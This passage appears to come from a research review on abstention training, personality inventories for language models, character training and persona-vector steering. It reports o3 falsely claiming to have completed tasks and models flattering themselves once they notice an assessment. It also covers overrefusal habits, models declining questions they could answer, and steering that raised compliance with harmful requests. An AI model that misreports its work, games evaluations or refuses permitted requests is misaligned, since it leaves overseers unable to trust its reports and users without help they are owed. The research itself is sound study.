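Li and colleagues tested the models on AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that checks whether a model abstains from answering questions that lack necessary details, make no sense or have no answer. Recall is the share of those questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are justified. The F1 score combines the two, so a model can't score well by abstaining on every question.

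The comparisons raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 67.2 to 69.4 and its F1 score from 60.8 to 66.4, relative to the standard training sequence. But the standard model was trained on far fewer examples. The F1 advantage was only 2 points over a model given a similar number of extra worked solutions. In the models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the extra solutions produced better abstention than the comparisons did. Li and colleagues also found some mislabelled questions in AbstentionBench, which makes small differences harder to trust.

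Their reinforcement learning results are more consistent. When they rewarded models for correct mathematics, models with the usual preparation became worse at abstaining at every size, losing 1.2 to 14.9 points of F1. Models that had first learned to compare solutions lost at most 4.9 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained slightly. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that rewarding only right answers encourages models to guess.

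Li and colleagues also trained a model directly on examples of abstention. It had a higher F1 score than the model trained on comparisons, but at 14 billion parameters it answered only 76.7% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2% for the other model. A developer that rewarded abstention without checking accuracy on answerable questions could easily miss this loss.

The work with Google Research staff and the ByteDance study both involve companies that develop commercial models, but both teams experimented on open models and present their results as research, not as product changes.

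### What OpenAI trained and what it measured

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show a large change in how often one of its models guesses. The table gives results on SimpleQA without web access. OpenAI published the abstention rates for the two smaller models. The rates for the larger models are the percentages left after subtracting right and wrong answers from 100%. The last column applies the threshold rule with t = 0.5, which subtracts one point for each error.

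| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | about 0% | 8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | about 5% | 15 |

Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, it made nearly three times as many errors. This comparison is the best illustration in the paper's announcement of how a benchmark can favour guessing. Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini was not cautious enough for a threshold of 0.5, since it would have scored higher by declining every question. It also seems to have declined some questions it could have answered correctly. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the instructions, gpt-5-thinking-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

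The larger model's willingness to abstain increased much less than the smaller model's. Of every 45 questions that gpt-5-thinking failed to answer correctly, it guessed on about 40.

These measurements don't show how OpenAI produced the change. OpenAI says one focus of GPT-5's training was reducing factual hallucinations, both when the model can search the web and when it relies on what it has learned. In that section of the system card, OpenAI doesn't mention a reward for abstaining or a target for calibration. It reports that gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer false claims than o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT, but a model can make fewer false claims by having learned more facts, searching better or making fewer claims overall.

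OpenAI describes its training for tasks a model cannot complete in much more detail. Its earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. To correct this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that needed hardware or network access the model didn't have. In others, a web browsing tool returned errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there.

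In tests of the same kinds, deceptive responses fell from 47% for o3 to 17% on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images. These tests closely resembled the training, so they don't measure how honest the model is on other kinds of tasks.

AbstentionBench is a better check because outside researchers created it and OpenAI describes it only as a test. Recall rose from 0.44 for o3 to 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking, a much smaller improvement. The new model still failed to abstain on almost half of the questions it should have declined. OpenAI published no precision figure, so the result doesn't show whether gpt-5-thinking also refuses more questions it could have answered than o3 did.

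The reward for admitting failure reaches the third step on the scale of evidence because OpenAI says it trained the model this way. OpenAI based the reward on its own observation of o3 and cites no psychological study as the reason for it. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, which is closer to unfaithfulness than to poor calibration.

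Kalai and colleagues' paper came out four weeks after GPT-5, so its publication could not have prompted the training. But OpenAI already knew their diagnosis, and explains in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to be overconfident, even when their internal reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Some of the same people may have influenced both documents, but OpenAI doesn't say that it used the threshold rule to train GPT-5.

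OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. The ranking allows a penalty for wrong answers equal to the reward for right ones (t = 0.5), which would train a model to answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong. It also allows a penalty nine times as large as the reward (t = 0.9), which would train a model to answer only when it was at least 90% sure.

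## Personality inventories given to language models

Besides a model's confidence, developers care about its general manner, such as whether it is warm, cautious or blunt. Psychologists have an easy way to describe such traits in people: the personality inventory, a questionnaire in which people rate statements about themselves and receive a score for each trait. Researchers have given inventories to dozens of language models since 2022, but they disagree about what the scores mean and whether the scores are related to a model's behaviour.

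### The Big Five and how to score them

Most of these studies use the Big Five, a set of broad traits that psychologists derived from the words people use to describe one another. The traits are openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and unstable moods). In people, Big Five scores help predict mortality, divorce and success at work, according to long-term research cited in *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026).

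Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted existing questionnaires into a Machine Personality Inventory, with a short version of 120 items. Each item gives the model a statement about itself, such as "You feel comfortable around people", and five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". Agreeing with this statement suggests extraversion, so "Very Accurate" scores 5 and "Very Inaccurate" scores 1. "You let things proceed at their own pace" suggests the opposite, so its scoring runs the other way. The score for a trait is the average over its items:

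score = (1/N) Σ f(answer)

N is the number of items for the trait, and f converts each answer into points. A model that chose "Very Accurate" for the first statement (5 points) and "Moderately Accurate" for the second (2 points) would score 3.5 on those two items.

The reversed items help expose a model that agrees with everything. BART, a small early model, scored exactly 3.00 for openness, and its answers had a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 2.00. A model would get both numbers by choosing "Very Accurate" every time if half the items scored 5 and half scored 1, so BART's middling score may not reflect a moderate personality.

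A researcher testing a model has to make several choices that rarely arise with people. The researcher can label the options with letters or numbers, and list them from agreement to disagreement or the reverse. The researcher can give the model all the items in one conversation or each in a new one. The model can write its answer, or the researcher can read the probability it assigns to each option. Written answers vary from run to run, so the researcher must also decide how many times to repeat each item and how much randomness to allow.

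### The case for inventories

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), from Google DeepMind and several universities, give the most thorough defence of the method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models on two Big Five inventories, of 300 and 44 items, and on 11 tests of related characteristics. To get the varied answers needed for the usual statistics, they combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options, producing 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

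They first checked reliability, meaning whether items for the same trait gave consistent results. They then checked whether the two inventories agreed with each other, and whether their scores correlated with scores on other tests as they do in people. For example, agreeable people tend to report less aggression.

Post-trained models did much better than base models. The average correlation between matching traits on the two inventories was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model. It was about zero for the three base versions of Llama 2 but ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 for their chat versions. Larger post-trained models also tended to give more consistent answers than smaller ones.

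Jiang and colleagues report a similar pattern in six models. They say that two of the post-trained ones, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, were as consistent as people, based on a comparison with 619,150 human responses. Their figures support this for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5. Across the five traits, the standard deviations were 0.99 to 1.06 for people, 0.87 to 1.08 for Alpaca, and 1.22 to 1.76 for GPT-3.5, whose answers were more scattered than people's on every trait.

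Both groups also used prompts to give models chosen personalities. Serapio-García and colleagues described each trait at nine levels, with adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". Flan-PaLM 540B's scores at the lowest and highest levels differed by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Four models then wrote social media posts under the same instructions, and a separate program estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

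This is good evidence that a model can play a character consistently, but much weaker evidence about how it behaves when nobody assigns it one. An instruction to be extremely anxious will change both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two will agree even if the model's ordinary score predicts nothing. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) makes a related objection to the reliability statistics, comparing the simulated respondents to one person who takes a test many times while pretending to be different people.

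Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that developers could use inventories to predict toxic behaviour before release, and could tune models towards traits that go with desirable values. Their experiments changed only the prompts, so they didn't test whether training on such scores would work.

### Format and flattering answers

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300 statements in three formats taken from earlier studies, including the one by Jiang and colleagues. They set the models to give almost no random variation. ChatGPT's average scores were:

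| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Plain rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 |

ChatGPT appeared very outgoing or rather reserved depending on the format. All five scores, including neuroticism, fell together, so the format probably changed how ChatGPT used the rating scale in general. The researchers also reversed the order of the options, which has little effect on people's answers. Across the format and order changes, ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons, and the Llama models' scores did so in 19 to 26.

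These models are old, but the problem hasn't clearly gone away in newer ones. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about the same tendencies using both direct statements and short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

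A model's answers can also change when a prompt includes more of the questionnaire. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many of 100 Big Five items appeared in each prompt. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, and every trait moved in the direction that people tend to admire. All eight models in the comparison shifted this way, and the newer and larger ones generally shifted more.

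Salecha and colleagues think the models respond to signs that someone is assessing them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five items at once. Rewriting every statement in its negative form cut the bias by roughly half. Presenting each item in a separate conversation, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, should also limit the bias.

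The flattering pattern appears in more recent scores too. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) reports results from giving GPT-5 a 44-item inventory 20 times. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 in a human sample. The results varied little between runs, but every run used the same questionnaire prompt, so GPT-5 might answer differently in another format.

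Some clinical questionnaires include checks for careless or exaggerated answers. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted one such questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" 96% of the time. Another check, for contradictory answers, identified models with unreliable scores. A developer could easily use these checks, although a model can pass them and still describe itself wrongly.

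### Scores before and after post-training

If a developer uses the same prompt each time, an inventory may still show how training changed a model's answers. *The Personality Illusion* compares six open base models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. The researchers gave each model a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-control, running every combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness three times.

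The post-trained models scored higher for openness and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism, while extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. Their Big Five answers also varied 40% less. The paper gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations, but these figures come from a regression that predicts whether a model had been post-trained, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

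Training a model to be a polite and helpful assistant would likely produce such answers, even if nobody was trying to reduce its neuroticism. In this study, therefore, training affected the scores rather than the other way around.

Anthropic has been able to measure such scores since 2022. In the work that also tested sycophancy, Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write statements that someone with a certain trait would or wouldn't make. They then asked models whether each statement was something they would say, yes or no. A model scores higher for agreeableness, for example, if it accepts the agreeable statements and rejects the disagreeable ones.

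Anthropic employees made these questions, which meet the practical requirements of an evaluation. But that doesn't show that Anthropic used the results to train Claude. Only a statement from Anthropic that a trait score led it to change Claude's training could establish that.

### Whether scores predict conduct

*The Personality Illusion* also tests whether 12 post-trained models' scores were related to how the models behaved. The models played a card game that measures risk-taking, matched words with social groups to reveal stereotypes, and twice rated their confidence in their answers to factual questions. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

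Only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, which is close to chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but did not detectably affect their sycophancy.

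However, people's answers often predict their behaviour poorly too. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites a review in which questionnaires and behavioural tests of the same characteristic correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. The Big Five describe tendencies across many situations, so one card game may be too narrow a test of them.

Several of the same researchers therefore tried more specific questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five with questions about a particular action the respondent is about to take, based on the theory of planned behaviour. One item was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They tested 11 models on four tasks.

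When models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, their answers to the specific questions had average correlations with behaviour of 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. For stereotyping, the correlation was −0.59, so models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more biased answers. The researchers expected this reversal from similar results in people, but it would mislead a developer who trusted the stated intention. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Only 3 of 88 tests were significant, fewer than chance alone would usually produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

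In separate conversations, the link held for stereotyping and honesty but not for sycophancy. The earlier sycophancy result may therefore have arisen because the model could see its own answers and continued in the same way. Customers don't normally start a conversation by giving the model a questionnaire, so the test with separate conversations is more relevant to developers.

Contreras removed another possible explanation for the poor predictions by writing questions specifically for language models. His 300 items covered habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. He gave them to each of 25 models 30 times and found five groups of related answers, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample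 of 300.

The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Guardedness is the most telling case, because people and the language-model judges agreed fairly well on which models were guarded (0.63), while the models' own answers correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

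The human ratings were not very reliable, so even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.78 with them, but this limit leaves most of the gap unexplained. Contreras's result also matters to companies that use one model to grade another. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions matched the language-model judges' ratings (0.53) better than the human ratings (0.18). The evidence for this difference is weak, but a developer who checked a questionnaire only against such judges might conclude that it worked.

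Assigning a personality to a language model can change how it behaves. Sakai and colleagues found this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Each player earns more in a round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all cooperated more when the prompt included their own Big Five scores. When the researchers set one trait at a time to its lowest or highest value, agreeableness had the largest effect. GPT-3.5 also cooperated more with an opponent that always defected, which left it open to exploitation.

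This differs from the result for sycophancy in *The Personality Illusion*, perhaps because "agreeable" is almost an instruction to cooperate in such a game but gives less guidance on a moral dilemma. The game study, like the study of social media posts, tests a personality supplied in the prompt, so it doesn't show that a developer could measure two models without such a prompt and predict which would cooperate more.

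### What a score could tell a developer

An inventory score measures how a model answers certain questions in a certain format. Developers can also use it to see how those answers changed after training, if they keep the prompt and number of items the same. The best evidence for this comes from fairly small open models, but a company could run the same comparison on its own models. A sudden rise in neuroticism between two versions would be a reason to read some conversations and look for a change in tone, although it wouldn't show that users would notice one.

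The evidence doesn't support using Big Five scores to predict how a model will treat users. Questions about a specific behaviour predict it better, but mainly when the model answers them just before the task. A developer could use either measure to decide what to investigate, but would need to test behaviour directly before choosing between two models or changing a reward.

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on conscientiousness (4.69 compared with 4.12). Sakai and colleagues suggest that this might reflect GPT-5's lower rate of hallucination. But a developer could count hallucinations directly, and would learn more from examples of the remaining errors than from the personality score.

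## Where character training gets its traits

Character training is post-training aimed at broad, stable traits such as curiosity or honesty, and Anthropic has used it on Claude since 2024. Psychologists have studied such traits in people for decades, so developers might have used their research to choose which traits to aim for, or they might have borrowed only its vocabulary. Developers might also have worked out the traits themselves from moral philosophy and ideas about what makes a good product.

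### The list of traits for Claude 3

*Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic gave this training to Claude 3, the first Claude to receive it. Staff began with a list of traits written as statements by Claude, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then wrote messages a user might send that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. With the list in its prompt, it wrote several responses to each message and ranked them by how well they matched the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits.

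No person wrote or ranked the responses, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour and adjusted the list by hand. Anthropic doesn't explain how they checked. Its account mentions no personality inventory, psychologist or psychometric result.

Anthropic's stated reasons for its choice of traits are mainly ethical. It starts from people we admire, who are curious, truthful without being unkind, and able to see many sides of an issue, and then asks how Claude should treat users whose beliefs differ widely. Anthropic argues that adopting each user's views would be insincere, and that "middle" views would still be a single political and moral outlook. It also considered it misleading to train Claude to claim that it has no opinions, because models pick up biases in training. Anthropic therefore wanted Claude to be honest about its leanings and open to other views.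 It also draws on philosophy when discussing whether Claude is sentient. Anthropic had previously trained models to deny being sentient or avoid the subject, but for Claude 3 it used only a trait that described the question as difficult and unresolved.

One trait, not just saying what people want to hear, does match a research finding. Anthropic's researchers had published two studies of sycophancy by the end of 2023, and a model with this trait would be less sycophantic. But Anthropic says it objects to pandering because pandering is insincere, and it mentions neither study. The link therefore reaches only the first step on the scale of evidence.

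Anthropic also considers whether character is a product feature. It says some users found Claude 3 more engaging, possibly because of its character training, but that this wasn't the main goal and an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, made a similar point to reporters in 2025. According to *How Anthropic Builds Claude's Personality* (Kantrowitz, 2025), she suggested asking what an ideal human would do in Claude's position, and compared Claude to a "well-liked traveler" who adjusts to local customs without pandering.

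Kantrowitz reports that people write the example messages and responses, whereas Anthropic wrote in 2024 that Claude generated all of them. The company may have switched methods or used both.

### Claude's constitution

In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. This is unusually good evidence that a written account of a model's character reached its weights, because an outsider found the text in the model before Anthropic published it.

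Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published the full version of *Claude's Constitution* on 21 January 2026. They hope Claude's character will include intellectual curiosity, warmth, playful wit, directness, openness to other views, and a deep commitment to honesty and ethics. In the section on ethics, their main aim is for Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"* sorts many of the traits under philosophical headings, such as phronesis (good judgement) and parrhesia (the willingness to tell unwelcome truths). Several of the traits would also fit under openness or agreeableness in the Big Five, so we can't tell from the list which field they came from.

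The online edition, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, gives more detail on who chose the traits. Askell wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on the model's "nature, identity, and psychology". Several Claude models gave feedback and supplied some first drafts, so earlier training may have influenced how the text describes what later models should be like.

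Anthropic thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including a Catholic priest and a bishop. It doesn't give most of their professions, so readers can't tell from the list whether any are psychologists. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the company worked with outside experts in areas where AI poses higher risks. In its announcement, Anthropic says it will probably consult experts in psychology, law, philosophy and theology on future versions, but it doesn't say that a psychologist commented on this version.

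Psychology has a clearer role in the discussion of "psychological security". Anthropic wants Claude to have a settled sense of its identity, and argues that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse than self-assured people, because fear distorts judgement. Anthropic uses this claim about human psychology to justify the trait, but it cites no study in that passage, and anyone could make the same argument from everyday experience.

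A finding about models did influence how Anthropic wrote the document. Anthropic says that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on Claude's understanding of who it is, and gives this as a reason to explain its rules and rely mainly on judgement. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this didn't serve the person, it might generalise this and become the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Since Anthropic says the finding shaped a document it trains on, the link reaches the third step. However, Anthropic cites no study in the passage, and research on how the effects of narrow training spread has come largely from machine learning and AI safety.

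### OpenAI's specification and personality settings

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Character Training* that OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists desired traits as well as rules. They mention only Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of companies that do character training, and note that full details of the methods are not public.

OpenAI's best-documented change to its models' manner is the training against sycophancy in GPT-5. OpenAI made this change after users had noticed the fault, and did not say it was based on a theory of personality.

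OpenAI also lets users choose ChatGPT's personality. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added presets called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. These are recognisable conversational styles, not positions on the scales of a personality inventory. Switching between them doesn't retrain the model. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to adopt such styles well, but that would teach it flexibility more than any particular set of traits.

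### An open version of character training

Maiya and colleagues published a complete method for character training that anyone can use. They worked with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the smaller model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers used direct preference optimization to make the smaller model more likely to produce responses like the larger one's. They then trained the smaller model on 10,000 texts it had written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself.

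This additional stage made the personas more stable. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then answered the prompt "Tell me more". A separate classifier predicted the persona from this second answer. Its F1 scores for the three models were 0.66 to 0.84 after the first stage and 0.86 to 0.95 after both.

Psychological testing of models directly influenced how Maiya and colleagues measured character. They cite *The Personality Illusion* and another study as evidence that models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable, so they measured choices instead. They gave a model two trait words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. GLM 4.5 Air then guessed the trait from the model's response to an ordinary request. They used 25,000 such choices to calculate a rating for each of about 150 traits,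 much as chess organisations rate players. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

Using GLM 4.5 Air as both teacher and judge is a weakness. If its training examples reflect an odd interpretation of "supportive", the smaller models will learn that interpretation and the same model will rate their responses as supportive. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend checks by people and other models.

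They also report that only the misaligned persona notably reduced general ability. But in their own results, Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the "flourishing" persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths. Its score on another test, Winogrande, rose from 59.5% to 70.2%. Evidently even a benign persona can change scores on tests that have little to do with manner.

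The researchers wrote the personas by hand rather than drawing them from personality research, and revised them after early tests. They based the flourishing persona on the principle "do what's best for humanity". Evan Hubinger, a co-author, works at Anthropic and helped with the constitution, but the paper doesn't report that any company uses this method in a product.

### Tracking traits inside a model

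In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which locate a trait in the internal numbers a model calculates as it processes text. Researchers start from a description of the trait in ordinary language and collect responses that show it and responses that don't. They then subtract one average from the other:

v = (average internal numbers with the trait) − (average without it)

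The result, v, is a direction inside the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that adding a multiple of v while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also use v to check whether the trait is getting stronger during training.

The method's most direct use in training is preventative steering. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn from documents that would also make it sycophantic. The developer adds the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Because the vector already makes the model behave sycophantically during training, fitting the documents requires less change to the weights toward that trait.

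Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this on three open models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). Without steering, fine-tuning on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination raised each model's score for that trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores with the strongest steering they tried. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training on the hallucination data, without and with steering.

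| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% to 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% to 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% to 6.3% |

Steering limited the traits but was far from preventing them. The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination, perhaps because training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals. For sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and sometimes harmful. On one safety test, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

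*VSPO* (2026), which describes a related training method, notes other limits of steering. The effects depend heavily on how researchers construct the vector and where in the model they apply it, and one vector may affect several traits at once.

The traits chosen for persona vectors can come from psychology but don't need to. The textbook describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five traits, and combined them to control several traits together. Personality research supplied those targets. Sycophancy and hallucination, by contrast, became targets because they are familiar faults in assistants.

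Vectors have also helped show where a model's traits come from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from very early in pretraining can still steer the finished assistant. A model seems to learn what humour or impoliteness looks like from ordinary text, well before character training. This may be why Anthropic's method needs only a short list of trait words, since Claude has already learned roughly what "curious" means. Post-training still affects which traits appear by default. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the default traits of two open models generally followed their training and matched experts' views of what was desirable for 16 of 17 traits relevant to clinicians.

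None of these works reports that a developer used persona vectors to train a commercial model. Lindsey gave detailed feedback on the constitution's discussion of Claude's nature and psychology, so at least one researcher behind the method influenced a document that Anthropic trains on. The acknowledgements don't describe what he changed or whether the vectors played any role.

### Training beliefs and symptoms into models

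Some researchers have taken their training targets directly from clinical psychology. In Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, a person's core beliefs about themselves shape what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. If language models work in a similar way, training a model on a few reactions that express a core belief should also change its behaviour in other situations.

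In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions used to train a given copy expressed the same belief, which was one of six: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. The replies almost never named the belief.

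The models then answered a questionnaire that clinicians had written. Each item had six replies, one for each belief. Wu and colleagues looked at kinds of response that the training had not covered, such as coping with a problem or explaining why something happened. Before training, the models chose each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards they chose the trained belief's reply 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect.

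A change in questionnaire answers might mean little, so the researchers also tested behaviour in three of the models. Versions trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" far more often than versions trained to believe they were capable. Even on factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" versions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. When that option wasn't available, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. The researchers had predicted this result. They had also predicted that models trained to believe they were worthless would state a need of their own less often.

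Some results did not fit Beck's theory. Training on the belief of being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour, and it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". The shift in questionnaire answers was also largely independent of the situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score in a neutral context, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model may have learned to prefer certain kinds of sentence whatever the question. That makes "belief" a less convincing description, but it doesn't explain the extra "I don't know" answers.

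Those answers give developers a reason to be careful about how they write a character. One of Maiya and colleagues' personas is remorseful, apologises too much and downplays its own skills. They didn't include it in their tests of general ability. Those tests also scored the probabilities of fixed answers, so they could not have caught a model that knows an answer but declines to give it. Wu and colleagues' result also gives some support to Anthropic's argument for a secure character, although they didn't test Claude.

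In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two open models on choices. They used the symptoms of depression and paranoid personality disorder in the DSM-5, a standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, to generate 1,000 everyday scenarios for each condition. The models learned to pick the unhealthy option from a list of four by giving only its number.

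The training affected the models' language even though they had produced no sentences during it. After "I feel", one model trained on healthy choices gave "grateful" a probability of 40%, while "tired", "sad" and "nothing" were the likeliest words after depressive training. Milano and Marocco also measured the probability each Qwen model gave to unhealthy answers on clinical questionnaires:

| Choices used in training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
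|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Negative in general | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In the last row, training on generally negative choices raised the depression score almost as much as training on depressive ones, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything specific to depression. The depressive model's paranoia score stayed low, which is stronger evidence that it did. No clinician checked the scenarios, and the tests covered questionnaire answers and text, not how the models would treat a user.

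Both studies used small datasets that a developer could easily produce. They also compared versions of the same model that differed only in the psychological content of their training data, as the fourth step requires. But the researchers wanted to test theories and study side effects, and neither group reports that a developer has used its data in a product.

### Personality research, trait language or ethics

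There is therefore strong evidence that experimenters have used personality research directly, but none for commercial models. Researchers have taken training targets from Beck's theory and the DSM-5, and steering targets from the Big Five. Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same, but none of the accounts of their character work discussed here attributes a trait to an inventory score or a theory of personality.

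Conceptual influence from personality psychology is harder to rule out. Anthropic writes about traits, dispositions and psychological security, and wants a character that stays stable across situations, which is roughly what personality psychologists mean by a trait. But the Big Five come from everyday language, so anyone who lists admirable qualities in plain English will overlap with a personality inventory, whether or not they have read one.

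The public record best supports the view that Anthropic developed Claude's traits from ethics, independently of cognitive-science findings. Philosophers wrote most of the constitution, and Anthropic defends its choices with arguments about honesty, respect for users and good judgement. Commercial considerations probably had some influence too, since Anthropic admits in the constitution that its commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. OpenAI's preset personalities look more like product design, since users can pick whichever they enjoy.

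Research on models seems to have affected how developers train a character more than which character they choose. Anthropic explained its rules because it believed that training on a narrow behavior affects behavior more broadly, and Maiya and colleagues measured models' choices because studies had found models' self-descriptions unreliable. Neither decision required accepting a psychologist's account of what a good personality is.

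## Biases, theory of mind and other findings with no known effect

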